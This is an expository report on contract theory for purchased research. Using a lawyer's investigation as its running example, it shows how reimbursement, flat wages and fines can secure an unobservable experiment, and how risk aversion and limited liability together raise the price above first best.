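# Paying for research that cannot be observed: moral hazard, risk aversion and limited liability in contracts for information

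## What does a principal buy when it pays for research?

In a contract for information, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to find something out. A government that subsidises a vaccine trial is a principal, and so is a football club that employs scouts. These contracts involve moral hazard: the agent's actions matter to the principal, but the principal cannot observe them, so the contract cannot depend on them. In most work on moral hazard the hidden action is how hard the agent works, but here it is which investigation the agent carries out. The question is how much more the principal pays because it cannot observe that choice.

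A principal may have to pay for what research finds, even if it would prefer to pay for how the research is done. *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (Yoder 2022) explains why with the example of a company that hires an outside lawyer to investigate a possible claim against a supplier before deciding whether to sue. The lawyer chooses which witnesses to question and which documents to request. If the first few documents reveal gross negligence, there is little reason to go on, so the lawyer stops and hands over the file. The client can see that the evidence is strong, but not what the lawyer would have done if those documents had shown nothing of interest. One lawyer would have spent another month in the archives, while another would have made two phone calls and stopped. Both deliver the same file if the first documents are damning, so a fee that depends on the file must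 pay them the same.

### Beliefs before and after

Economists who model such contracts reduce the lawyer's work to its effect on beliefs. The *state* is the unknown fact being researched, here whether the claim is sound. The *prior* is the probability that the client and lawyer give to the claim being sound before anyone investigates, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it once they know what the investigation found. An *experiment* is any way of investigating the state. For this purpose, the posteriors it may lead to and the probability of each describe it completely. The *result* of an experiment is the posterior it actually produces.

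Not every pair of lists is possible, because the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to the prior. Suppose 40 of 80 claims like this one are sound, so the prior is 1/2. The lawyer's search finds good evidence in 30 of the 40 sound cases and 10 of the 40 unsound ones. The client then has 40 strong files, 30 of them sound, and 40 weak files, 10 of them sound. A strong file therefore raises the probability that the claim is sound to 3/4, and a weak one lowers it to 1/4. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 1/2, the prior.

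The posteriors must average to the prior because sorting claims into piles does not make any more of them sound. If 40 of 80 claims are sound, an experiment that led to a posterior of 3/4 half the time and 1/2 the other half would need 30 sound claims in one pile and 20 in the other, which is 10 more than there are. This is the only restriction. Yoder relies on a result by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) that any list of posteriors, with probabilities that make them average to the prior, corresponds to some possible investigation. A researcher can therefore choose how far the results spread, and whether they are rare and strong or frequent and mild, but cannot make the news good on average.

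Suppose the lawyer agreed to run the search that ends at 1/4 or 3/4, but gives up as soon as disappointing evidence has pulled the probability down to 0.4. The possible results are now 0.4 and 3/4, with probabilities 5/7 and 2/7. If the search ends at 3/4, the client cannot tell from the file whether the lawyer was diligent or was ready to quit early. The client can detect the shortcut only if the search ends at 0.4 and the client can check the lawyer's account of the evidence. Yoder also gives a more abstract version, in which everyone can watch a noisy signal that drifts differently in the two states. The researcher stops watching once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Someone who sees the researcher stop at the upper limit learns nothing about where the lower limit was.

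### What an experiment costs

Quitting early is tempting because it is cheaper, and to say how much cheaper the theory needs a rule that puts a cost on every possible experiment. The papers on this problem mostly use *posterior-separable* costs. The rule assigns a cost c(p) to each posterior p, and an experiment costs the average of c(p) over its results:

cost of experiment = sum over results of (probability of p) × c(p)

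In Yoder's model, c(p) comes from a measure of uncertainty, H, which is a concave function of the probability. In the usual examples, H is high when the two states are about equally likely and low when one is nearly certain. Yoder sets c(p) = H(prior) − H(p), so an experiment's cost is the uncertainty it removes on average. Because H is concave, an experiment always costs more if it spreads its posteriors further apart.

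Two measures of uncertainty turn up again and again. One is H(p) = p(1 − p), which gives the quadratic cost. The other is entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), borrowed from information theory. Writing p₀ for the prior, the two costs are

quadratic: c(p) = (p − p₀)²

entropy: c(p) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

These expressions differ from H(p₀) − H(p) by a multiple of (p − p₀). That term averages to zero in every experiment, because the posteriors average to the prior, so removing it does not change what any experiment costs. With the term removed, c(p) is zero and flat at the prior, which is convenient because research that leaves beliefs unchanged costs nothing and research that barely changes them costs almost nothing.

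This report uses two experiments as running examples. Neither comes from the papers, and the figures derived from them were calculated for this report. The *balanced experiment* is the search just described, with a prior of 1/2 and results of 1/4 and 3/4. The *lopsided experiment* investigates a claim that is unlikely to be sound. Its prior is 0.2, so 16 of 80 such claims are sound. The search produces damning evidence in 10 of the 80 cases, and 9 of those 10 claims are sound. It produces a thin file in the other 70, of which 7 are sound.

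| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Results | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Probabilities | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.875 and 0.125 |
| Quadratic c(p) of each result | 0.0625 and 0.0625 | 0.01 and 0.49 |
| Cost of the experiment, quadratic | 0.0625 | 0.07 |
| Cost of the experiment, entropy | 0.131 | 0.175 |

The quadratic cost is the one to keep in mind from here on. For the lopsided experiment it is 0.875 × 0.01 + 0.125 × 0.49 = 0.07, and seven-eighths of that total comes from the damning result, which occurs one time in eight. The 0.49 is not a bill that reaches the lawyer on the day the damning document appears. The model charges the lawyer 0.07 for the experiment as a whole, and c(p) is a way of dividing the total among the results. (The entropy figures are in different units, so only their ratio is worth comparing. Entropy makes the lopsided search about a third dearer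 than the balanced one, where the quadratic formula makes it 12% dearer.)

The lawyer who stops at 0.4 instead of 1/4 bears a cost of 5/7 × 0.01 + 2/7 × 0.0625 = 0.025, which is 40% of the cost of the balanced experiment. The client cannot directly see this saving when the search ends well.

### The price if the principal could watch

*Hidden choice* is the assumption that the principal can neither observe which experiment the agent chose nor write a contract that depends on it. Results are *verifiable* when the contract can refer to them directly. Yoder points out that US law requires drug companies to register clinical trials and report their findings, and that professional rules require lawyers to tell clients what they need to know to decide whether to sue. Results are *unverifiable* when the principal has only the agent's report, as with a scout's opinion of a young player. Pay can still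 depend on the state if the state is later revealed. A *scoring rule* is a payment that depends on both the reported probability and the state that occurs.

The order of events also matters. In the model for unverifiable results in *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023), the principal offers a contract and the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who refuses takes an *outside option* worth v0, which for the lawyer might be the income from another client. An agent who accepts chooses an experiment, learns the result in private, and then either reports or walks away and takes v0. Walking away at this stage is called *interim exit*, and some models leave it out. Payment comes at the end, once everyone knows the state.

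Whitmeyer and Zhang measure pay in *utils*, the units of utility the agent gets from it. The agent's overall payoff is the utils received minus the cost of the experiment. If the agent is risk-neutral, every util costs the principal the same amount of money, so we can treat utils as money. A risk-averse agent gets less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before, so each extra util costs the principal more. If the agent's utility is the square root of pay, one util costs $1 and two utils cost $4.

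Now suppose the principal can watch after all and can write the experiment into the contract. The best offer is simple: a fixed wage if the agent runs the agreed experiment, and nothing otherwise. To make the agent accept, the wage must be worth the outside option plus the cost of the research, v0 + C utils. In money that comes to

first-best payment = v⁻¹(v0 + C)

where v converts money into utils and v⁻¹ converts it back. Economists call this outcome the *first best*, and it is the yardstick for every contract that follows. For a risk-neutral lawyer with an outside option of zero, the first-best payment is 0.0625 for the balanced experiment and 0.07 for the lopsided one.

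When the principal can see the experiment, the wage should be fixed, because varying pay with the result adds no useful incentive and a risk-averse agent must be compensated for the variation. Suppose the lawyer, whose utility is the square root of pay and whose outside option is worth 1 util, runs the balanced experiment. A fixed wage worth 1.0625 utils costs the client 1.129 in money. If the client instead paid 0.5625 utils after one result and 1.5625 after the other, the lawyer's expected utility would be the same, but the client's expected cost would rise to 1.379.

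At the first best, the agent earns just enough to take the job. Any pay above the outside option and the cost of the research is *rent*, for which the principal gets nothing in return. Rent is hard to avoid under *limited liability*, a rule that the agent's pay cannot fall below a floor, here zero. The floor does not hurt a principal who can observe the research, because the first-best wage is never negative. It matters when the principal wants to threaten the agent with a fine.

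How much a price increase matters depends on what the research is worth. Suppose the client gains 1 by suing on a sound claim and loses 1 by suing on an unsound one. Without research, it can do no better than zero in either example. The balanced experiment leads to a lawsuit half the time, with an expected gain of 0.5 when it does, so it is worth 0.25. The lopsided experiment leads to a lawsuit one time in eight, with an expected gain of 0.8, so it is worth 0.1. At first-best prices, the client's net gain is 0.1875 from the balanced experiment and 0.03 from the lopsided one. If hiding the choice of experiment added 0.04 to each price, the client would still order the balanced experiment but would no longer order the lopsided one.

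### An amount of effort and a choice of experiment

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) is the classic treatment of moral hazard. The agent's effort and luck together determine a payoff, and the principal sees the payoff but not the effort. A fixed wage would shield a risk-averse agent from luck, but it would also remove the reason to work. Pay therefore has to vary with the payoff, which exposes the agent to risk, and Holmstrom proved that under fairly general conditions the best available contract is strictly worse than the first best. In the paper's example of a machine repairman, whose effort determines how long the machine can be expected to run, effort drops from 1 to 1/2 when it cannot be observed. If the agent is risk-neutral and pay can be negative, the loss disappears. Suppose effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. The principal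 can pay 1.5 after a success and collect 0.5 after a failure, so an agent who works hard receives 1 on average, which just covers the effort. If pay cannot fall below zero, the bonus for success has to be 2 to make effort worthwhile. The agent then receives 1.5 on average and keeps 0.5 as rent.

In the textbook model, the agent chooses a single quantity, *effort*, which determines the odds of every outcome. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, lists a lawyer serving a client among the situations this model covers. That seems right for a lawyer who drafts contracts by the hour, but a single quantity leaves out too much of what an investigating lawyer chooses. Yoder's lawyer decides which witnesses and documents to examine as well as how many hours to work. Similarly, a vaccine developer decides how large the trial should be, whether to compare the vaccine with a placebo or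 another vaccine, and whether to count infections or only severe disease.

The running example shows that the same level of effort can produce research of very different value. From a prior of 1/2, suppose a search proves the claim beyond doubt one time in five and otherwise leaves the probability at 3/8. Its quadratic cost is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.015625 = 0.0625, the same as the balanced experiment's. To a client who gains 1 or loses 1 from a lawsuit, the search is worth 0.2, a little less than the balanced experiment's 0.25. A client who would instead lose 9 by suing on an unsound claim sues only when the probability is above 0.9. For that client the balanced experiment is worthless, because it never raises the probability above 3/4, while the other search is still worth 0.2. A contract that secured the right amount of effort could therefore easily leave this client with research it cannot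 use.

Research is not the only work that allows this flexibility. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) reviews several models in which a worker can shape the whole distribution of output, including one by Diamond (1998) in which the worker may choose any distribution at a cost that depends on its average. Research differs because the average is fixed in advance at the prior. More research spreads the results further apart without changing that average, whereas more work in the usual effort model makes high output more likely. The principal can therefore infer little about diligence from a disappointing result. A lawyer who carries out the lopsided experiment exactly as agreed will still deliver a thin file seven times out of eight.

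Holmström observes that the best contract in the simple effort model looks like the work of a statistician. With two levels of effort available, the principal pays more after outcomes that are likelier under high effort than under low effort, and less after the others. A principal who buys research has to rule out more than one alternative. The agent could switch to any other set of posteriors that averages to the prior, including sets that share a result with the experiment the principal wanted, and the pay has to make the wanted experiment at least as attractive as each of these. If the principal cannot verify the results, the pay must also make the agent prefer to report them truthfully.

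### Where the literature began

Whitmeyer and Zhang trace this line of work, known as delegated expertise, to three papers of the 1980s. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, studied an executive who must put in effort to learn how profitable various projects are and then pick one. The executive and the principal do not always agree on which project is best, and the company ends up with too few or too many risky projects, depending on the conditions. Demski and Sappington (1987), in *Delegated Expertise*, separated planning, in which an expert acquires information, from implementation, in which the expert acts on it. They argued that unverifiable planning creates a moral hazard problem in the decision too, even if carrying it out costs the expert nothing. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied a forecaster who can refine a forecast at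 a cost and whose expertise the buyer does not know.

Osband's forecaster chooses only how precise to be, which is close to choosing an amount of effort. The newer papers let the agent choose any experiment. Rappoport and Somma did so in 2017 for verifiable results. An earlier version of *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) reports that Rappoport and Somma found the principal can still get the experiment it wants at the first-best cost if the agent is risk averse or has limited liability, but not both.

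## How can pay steer an experiment the principal never sees?

Suppose the client can read the lawyer's whole file and work out from it exactly how likely the claim is to be sound. The client can then make the fee depend on that probability, called the posterior. In Rappoport's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Information Economics and Monotone Comparative Statics*, the contract may refer to the posterior that occurred, but not to the posteriors that might have occurred instead or to their probabilities.

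Even so, such fees can secure the first-best price as long as the agent is not both risk-averse and protected by limited liability. Rappoport (2017) gives this as a main finding of *Incentivizing Information Design*, a working paper with Valentin Somma. The contract for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability differs considerably from the one for a risk-averse agent without it, but both satisfy the same condition on pay.

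### The straight-line condition

Let u(p) be the pay, in utils, for a result p. The agent's payoff from an experiment is the average of u(p) − c(p) over its results. The agent can run any experiment whose results average to the prior, and will run the one with the highest payoff. The principal has to set u(p) so that the agent chooses the experiment the principal wants.

With two states and two target results, the agent is willing to run the target experiment if and only if some straight line L(p) satisfies

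u(p) = L(p) + c(p) at the target results

u(p) ≤ L(p) + c(p) at every other result

Moving c(p) to the other side shows why such a line is enough. The payoff u(p) − c(p) equals L(p) at the target results and is no higher than L(p) anywhere else, so no experiment can give the agent more than the average of L(p) over its results. Because L is a straight line, that average depends only on the average of p, which is the prior p₀ in every experiment. So no experiment is worth more to the agent than L(p₀) after the cost of the research, and the target experiment is worth exactly that. The agent accepts the contract if L(p₀) is at least v0, and anything above v0 is rent.

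The line condition is also necessary. Suppose the target results are l, below the prior, and h, above it, and some other result q gives the agent a payoff above the line through the payoffs at l and h. If q is higher than the prior, the agent can keep l and aim for q instead of h. The average payoff is then the height, at the prior, of the line from l to q, which is above the old line. If q is lower than the prior, the agent replaces l in the same way, and if q is the prior itself, the agent does no research. Yoder proves the condition in this form, building on Kamenica and Gentzkow's picture of the problem, in which a string is stretched over the top of a curve showing the agent's payoff from every result. The height of the string at the prior is the most the agent can earn.

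A contract can cover the agent's costs on average and still fail this test. Suppose the client wants a risk-neutral lawyer, whose outside option is zero, to run the lopsided experiment, with results 0.1 and 0.9. The client offers 0.07 for either of those results and nothing for any other. A lawyer who runs that experiment breaks even, but can do better by stopping as soon as the evidence makes the claim an even bet, instead of pressing on to 0.9. Out of 80 cases, the client then gets 60 thin files, 6 of them with sound claims, 20 files at 0.5, 10 of them with sound claims, and no damning files. Each thin file earns the lawyer 0.07 against a cost of 0.01, and each file at 0.5 earns nothing against a cost of 0.09, so the average payoff is 0.75 × 0.06 − 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225.

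The same problem is visible in the line. The lawyer's payoff is 0.06 at the result 0.1 and −0.42 at the result 0.9, so the line through those points is at −0.18 when the result is 0.5. Stopping at 0.5 should therefore give the lawyer no more than −0.18, but it gives −0.09.

### Reimbursing the cost of each result

If the agent is risk neutral, a flat line will do. Set L(p) = v0 for every p, and the condition becomes

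u(p) = v0 + c(p) at the target results

with no more than that at any other result. The principal pays the agent's outside option plus the part of the research cost that c(p) assigns to the result obtained. Since c(p) is never negative, pay is never negative either, and limited liability does not get in the way. The expected payment is v0 + C, the first-best price, so the agent earns no rent. Whitmeyer and Zhang identify this as the second proposition in Rappoport and Somma's paper.

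For the lopsided experiment with an outside option of zero, the client pays 0.01 for a thin file and 0.49 for a damning one. The average payment is 0.07, which equals the cost of the experiment. The method does not depend on the quadratic cost formula. With the entropy cost, the two fees would be 0.037 and 1.146, and the average would be 0.175, which again equals the cost of the experiment.

The fee for a damning file is 49 times as large, but the lawyer cannot make damning files more common without changing the other results too. The results must average to the prior of 0.2, so an experiment that ends at 0.9 more than one time in eight must sometimes end below 0.1. If the client pays nothing for results below 0.1, the lawyer bears the full cost of reaching them. The gap between the fees comes entirely from the cost formula, not from how useful each file is to the client.

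"Reimbursement" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the client is not refunding receipts. Yoder notes that the principal can directly cover any of the researcher's costs that a contract can refer to. For the lawyer, these might be court fees. The formula c(p) covers the work that the client cannot see. The fee also doesn't match the lawyer's costs in each case. Seven times in eight, the lawyer receives 0.01 for work that cost 0.07, but the eighth case makes up the difference, which is enough for a risk-neutral lawyer. Limited liability allows these losses because it sets a minimum for pay, not for pay minus the cost of the work.

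If the outside option is zero, limited liability forces the line to be zero everywhere. To keep the lawyer's payoff at zero, the line has to pass through zero at the prior. If it sloped, it would be negative on one side of the prior. Close to the prior on that side, c(p) is almost zero, so L(p) + c(p) would also be negative. The client would then have to fine a lawyer whose investigation barely changed anyone's mind, which limited liability rules out. Reimbursing the lawyer c(p) is therefore the only way to buy the experiment at the first-best price.

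### One wage for both results

A risk-averse lawyer wants extra money for accepting fees as different as 0.01 and 0.49. The square-root utility used earlier is undefined for negative pay, so suppose that x dollars give the lawyer 1 − e^(−x) utils. A fee of 0.49 utils then costs the client $0.67, and reimbursement costs $0.093 on average. A steady fee of 0.07 utils would cost only $0.073.

The client can pay that steady fee. The posteriors average to the prior, so adding any multiple of (p − p₀) to u(p) does not change the average pay of any experiment or the lawyer's ranking of experiments. Suppose the client starts from the reimbursement rule, u(p) = c(p), and adds −0.6 × (p − 0.2). This raises the fee for a thin file by 0.06, to 0.07, and cuts the fee for a damning file by 0.42, also to 0.07. The line L(p) now slopes down from 0.12 at p = 0 to −0.48 at p = 1, but it still passes through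 zero at the prior, so the lawyer still earns no rent. A lawyer who runs the lopsided experiment receives 0.07 utils whatever the search finds and bears no risk, so the client pays the first-best price.

The drawback is that the client must fine the lawyer for some other results. At 0.5 the line is at −0.18 and c(p) is 0.09, so a file at 0.5 must earn −0.09 utils or less. The earlier example, in which the client paid nothing for such a file, gives the same number. The lawyer gained 0.0225 on average by stopping at an even bet and produced a file at 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the fine that cancels the gain is 0.0225 ÷ 0.25 = 0.09.

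The table shows the pay for each target result under the two contracts. For other results, it shows the most the client can pay without giving the lawyer a reason to abandon the lopsided experiment.

| Result | Reimbursement (utils) | Single wage (utils) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.04 | at most 0.16 |
| 0.1 (target) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 (no research) | at most 0 | at most 0 |
| 0.3 | at most 0.01 | at most −0.05 |
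| 0.5 | at most 0.09 | at most −0.09 |
| 0.9 (target) | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 1 | at most 0.64 | at most 0.16 |

No result has a limit below −0.09, so the client can use the same fine for every result that breaks the agreement. It can promise the lawyer a wage of 0.07 utils for a file at 0.1 or 0.9 and a fine of 0.09 utils, about $0.086, for anything else. A lawyer who keeps to the agreement never pays the fine.

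This works because the lawyer cannot depart from the lopsided experiment without some risk of discovery. Only one experiment always ends at 0.1 or 0.9. The prior fixes how often each result must occur, seven-eighths of the time for 0.1 and one-eighth for 0.9, so the lawyer cannot quietly produce more thin files and fewer damning ones. Any other experiment sometimes produces a third result, which the client can see and punish, and that risk deters the lawyer before the search begins.

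Each limit in the right-hand column equals the reduction in uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀) − p(1 − p), which is the quadratic version of Yoder's original cost formula before any term in (p − p₀) is taken out. The client is equally uncertain at 0.1 and at 0.9, so the two files earn the same. At 0.5 the client is less certain than at the start, so the lawyer owes money, even though the lawyer has found real evidence, at a cost of 0.09, that a doubtful claim is worth a closer look. This fine offsets the overpayment for thin files, which earn 0.07 under this contract but account for only 0.01 of cost.

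(Other experiments need a different slope. For target results l and h that do not happen to lie equally far from 1/2, the client picks the slope that makes the two fees equal. With quadratic costs, a result p between them must earn less than the wage by at least (p − l) × (h − p).)

A single wage can cover only two target results. Because c(p) curves upwards throughout, a straight line plus c(p) can take any one value at most twice, so it could not give three results the same pay. This hardly matters for a client buying from a risk-neutral agent at the first-best price, because with two states a problem of this kind always has a best experiment with no more than two results. Yoder takes this fact from Kamenica and Gentzkow.

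The principal must also be able to collect the fine. A lawyer with the right to interim exit and an outside option of zero will leave rather than pay 0.09 for a file at 0.5. Whitmeyer and Zhang observe that their condition for preventing such exits closely resembles the limited liability rule in Rappoport and Somma's model. Under reimbursement, the lawyer receives v0 + c(p) for every target result, which is never less than v0, so a lawyer who has run the agreed search has no reason to leave.

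### Why ordinary effort is harder to buy

In the ordinary effort problem, limited liability leaves even a risk-neutral worker with a rent. In the earlier example the rent was 0.5, which is what the worker could expect to earn by doing nothing, since an idle worker still succeeds a quarter of the time and collects the bonus of 2. An idle lawyer earns nothing, because without research the probability stays at 0.2, and the client pays nothing for a file at 0.2.

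The range of things a researcher can choose does not by itself explain the difference. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) studies a worker with just as much freedom, who can choose any distribution of output. At each level of output the employer wants, the worker's utility from pay must equal the marginal cost of making that output slightly more likely, plus a constant. This condition looks very much like the one for research, but the worker may still earn a rent. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of a distribution depends on an average taken over the possible outputs. The worker earns a rent if the cost curves upwards as a function of that average, but not if it is linear.

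Reimbursement succeeds more because of the assumed form of the cost than because of anything special about research. Suppose a worker chooses the probability q of success at a cost of q², and the employer wants q = 1/2. The marginal cost there is 1, so the bonus must be 1. The worker receives 1/2 on average, bears a cost of 1/4 and keeps the other 1/4. If the cost is instead q/2, which is also 1/4 at q = 1/2, a bonus of 1/2 is enough and the worker keeps nothing. Posterior-separable costs are like the second case, because the cost of an experiment is the average of c(p). If the cost rose with the square of that average, limited liability would leave the researcher a rent too.

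Research does have an advantage when the worker is risk-averse. Georgiadis and colleagues find that once the employer has chosen a distribution of output, the pay that achieves it is fixed, except that the employer can raise or lower the worker's utility by the same amount at every output. The employer therefore cannot shift utility from high outputs to low ones. Unless the outputs the employer wants all have the same marginal cost, pay must vary and the worker must bear the risk.

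The average of p is 0.2 in every experiment, so the principal in a research contract can choose the slope of pay as well as the constant without changing the lawyer's incentives. Adding 0.6 × (p − 0.2) to the lawyer's fee changes only which files earn the money, whereas a worker paid an extra 0.6 for each unit of output produces more. The fixed average also means that a lawyer who must end at either 0.1 or 0.9 cannot change the probability of each, while a worker can often make low output more likely without ever producing an amount the employer did not expect.

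Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring the worker's action if the worker is risk neutral, or if there is no uncertainty, after the fact, about how the action led to the payoff. Under the single wage, a client with a risk-averse lawyer is close to the second case. Whether the search turns up damning evidence still depends on chance, and the client still cannot tell from a single file which experiment the lawyer ran. But some files could not have come from the agreed experiment, and the threat of a fine for those is enough to keep the lawyer to it.

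### What the contracts take for granted

Both contracts require the principal to know the agent's cost function. Under reimbursement, even a 10% error can change which experiment the agent runs. Suppose the client uses the quadratic formula, but the lawyer's true costs are 10% higher. The lopsided experiment then loses the lawyer 0.007 on average, so the lawyer does nothing. If the true costs are 10% lower and the client reimburses c(p) for every possible result, the lawyer does more research than the client asked for. A search that settles the matter, ending at 0 or 1, earns 0.16 on average and costs 0.144, for a gain of 0.016 compared with 0.007 from the lopsided experiment. Paying only for files at 0.1 and 0.9 would prevent this, though the lawyer would still keep the 0.007.

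The principal must also observe the posterior exactly, which takes more than seeing the evidence. Yoder sets aside cases in which the researcher can report selectively, as academics often can, and cases in which the outcome's meaning depends on something hidden. A bank that buys a credit score from a proprietary model can check the score, but may be unable to turn it into a probability of default without knowing how the model works. Small errors matter more under some versions of the contracts than under others. If the contract fines the lawyer for every file other than 0.1 and 0.9, a client who reads a damning file as 0.88 fines a lawyer who did nothing wrong. If the client instead paid the highest amount the line allows at every result, the file would earn 0.054 utils instead of 0.07, but the lawyer would then be indifferent among all experiments, including none.

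The agent must have no stake in the answer, or only a stake that the principal has allowed for. Rappoport's researcher has none, but a vaccine developer wants regulators to approve its vaccine and, as Yoder notes, might run trials without any subsidy for that reason. A principal who knew what each result was worth to the developer could subtract that amount from the pay for that result and leave the incentives unchanged. Limited liability may prevent this, however, because the pay may be less than the amount to be subtracted.

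Assuming that the agent can choose any experiment is less demanding than it looks. If some experiments are impossible, the agent has fewer ways to depart from the target, so a contract that deterred every departure still works, provided the target itself is feasible at the assumed cost. However, the principal can no longer be sure that no other contract would work, because a line may no longer be necessary.

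The first-best price leaves the agent indifferent, and the theory assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. A lawyer with an outside option of zero nets zero after costs whether they run the lopsided experiment or leave the file untouched. To avoid relying on goodwill, the client can add 0.001 utils to the fee for each target result. For any other file, the client pays nothing under reimbursement or keeps the fine under the single wage. The lawyer then strictly prefers the lopsided experiment, and any positive addition to the fee, however small, is enough.

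## When do risk aversion and limited liability together raise the price of research?

Reimbursing a lawyer for the cost of each result never requires a fine, but it makes the lawyer's pay vary with what the search finds. A fixed wage removes this variation, provided the client can fine the lawyer for any file that the agreed search could not have produced. If the lawyer dislikes risk and pay cannot fall below zero, the client usually must pay more than the first-best price.

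For the lopsided experiment, the single wage was 0.07 utils, backed by a fine of 0.09 for a file at 0.5. With a floor of zero, the client can only withhold the fee, so the lawyer again gains 0.0225 on average by choosing the results 0.1 and 0.5. The lawyer does better still by stopping even earlier, giving up on the strong evidence once the probability reaches about 0.365. The lawyer then earns 0.027 on average, hands over a thin file 62% of the time and never produces a damning one.

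A high enough wage would stop the lawyer from taking shortcuts. The lawyer earns the wage every time by carrying out the agreed search, but only three times in four by stopping at 0.5, so each extra util of wage adds a quarter of a util to the advantage of the agreed search. At a wage of 0.16 utils, no shortcut beats the agreed search. But 0.07 utils would compensate the lawyer for the research, so the lawyer keeps the other 0.09 as rent.

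### Results that all cost the same

Rappoport and Somma found that under both risk aversion and limited liability, the principal still gets its first-best outcome if and only if it wants a "symmetric" experiment, one in which every result costs the same to generate. That is, c(p) must take the same value at every target result.

The proof below and the numbers in the rest of this section are this report's own. For now, the outside option is zero.

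The previous section showed that when pay cannot fall below zero, reimbursement is the only way to buy an experiment at the first-best price, so pay must equal c(p) at each target result. But a risk-averse agent works for the first-best price only if pay is the same after every result. Both requirements can hold only if c(p) is the same at every target result, in which case reimbursement is a fixed wage and meets both.

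The balanced experiment passes this test. Its results, 1/4 and 3/4, each cost 0.0625, so the client can pay 0.0625 utils for either and nothing for any other file. A lawyer who plans to quit at 0.4 then collects the fee only two times in seven. The fee averages 0.018, which is less than the research cost of 0.025, so the client doesn't need a fine to discourage that plan.

The lopsided experiment fails because its two results have different costs, 0.01 and 0.49. With quadratic costs, two results cost the same only if they lie equally far from the prior, and each then occurs half the time. When the prior is 0.2, the upper result cannot be above 0.4, because the lower one cannot be below zero. The entropy cost allows results as far apart as 0 and 0.5. A client who stands to gain or lose the same amount from a lawsuit sues only when the claim is more likely sound than not, so under either formula,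 none of the searches available at the first-best price is useful to that client.

### Giving up rent to reduce risk

If the lawyer's utility is the square root of pay, providing u utils costs the client u² in money. The first-best price of the lopsided experiment is then 0.0049, the cost of a fixed wage worth 0.07 utils.

Pay at the target results is still a straight line L(p) plus c(p), and the client can choose any line that keeps L(p) + c(p) from going negative. If the lowest point of L(p) + c(p) were above zero, the client could cut pay by the same amount at every result, so the best contract must bring it down to exactly zero at some result, p*. With quadratic costs, that leaves a simple family of contracts:

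pay for each target result = (p − p*)² utils

and nothing for any other result. The client picks p*. Setting p* at the prior, 0.2, gives reimbursement, and setting it at 0.5, halfway between the targets, gives the flat wage of 0.16. In between are contracts that pay more than reimbursement for a thin file and less for a damning one.

The lawyer's rent is (p* − 0.2)², which is what the lawyer could earn by taking a shortcut to p*. If p* is 0.375, for instance, a lawyer can aim for 0.1, stop at 0.375 whenever the evidence turns out stronger, and accept no fee for those files. Thin files now pay enough to make this shortcut worth about 0.03 utils on average, so the lawyer must earn at least as much from the agreed search.

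Because the lawyer's pay in money is the square of its value in utils, the expected price is the square of the average pay in utils plus the variance of pay in utils. The squared average is what the client would spend if it could provide the same average utils through a fixed wage, and the variance is the extra cost of exposing the lawyer to risk.

| p* | Pay for a thin file (utils) | Pay for a damning file (utils) | Rent (utils) | Price without risk | Cost of risk | Total price |
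|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reimbursement) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0252 | 0.0301 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.0112 | 0.0176 |
| 0.375 (cheapest) | 0.075 | 0.276 | 0.0305 | 0.0101 | 0.0044 | 0.0145 |
| 0.5 (flat wage) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.0256 |

Reimbursement is the most expensive contract in the table, even though it leaves the lawyer no rent. It costs the client about six times the first-best price, and five-sixths of the money compensates the lawyer for the risk. The flat wage avoids all risk but overpays. The cheapest contract costs 0.0145, about three times the first-best price, and leaves the lawyer a rent of 0.0305 utils.

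Moving p* from 0.2 to 0.21 gives the lawyer a rent of only 0.0001 utils, but it narrows the gap between the two fees from 0.48 to 0.464 and lowers the price from 0.0301 to 0.0285. Rent grows with the square of the distance between p* and the prior, while the gap shrinks in proportion to that distance. When the two results have different costs, a client facing a risk-averse lawyer with limited liability should therefore always give up some rent. The client should raise p* until the next increase in pay for the common thin file costs as much as it saves on the rare damning one, which here happens at p* ≈ 0.375.

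Whitmeyer and Zhang say that Rappoport and Somma's paper studies a trade-off of this kind, in which the cheapest contract also makes a line touch a curve. Whitmeyer and Zhang find a similar trade-off, for different reasons, when the principal cannot verify the findings. Clark and Reggiani, in *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021), study an agent who also makes the decision. When that agent is risk-averse, one part of the pay again both insures the agent and offsets the temptation to take risks that limited liability creates.

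### Why rare, conclusive findings are expensive

Rappoport and Somma say that agency costs are large for experiments that are uninformative with high probability but occasionally produce conclusive evidence. This is because the probabilities after each possible result must average to the prior. If a damning file turns up only once for every seven thin ones, it has to move the probability seven times as far as a thin one does. With quadratic costs, it then accounts for 49 times as much cost. Reimbursement therefore ties almost all of the lawyer's pay to an event that usually doesn't happen.

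With quadratic costs, square-root utility and a zero outside option, the increase over the first-best price depends only on how rare the stronger result is. If there are r weak results for every strong one, then

reimbursement costs r + 1/r − 1 times the first-best price

the cheapest contract costs (1 + r)³ ÷ [r × (1 + ∛r)³] times the first-best price

| Frequency of the stronger result | Reimbursement | Flat wage | Cheapest contract |
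|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 8 (lopsided experiment) | 6.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 20 | 18 | 28 | 8.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 638 | 57 |

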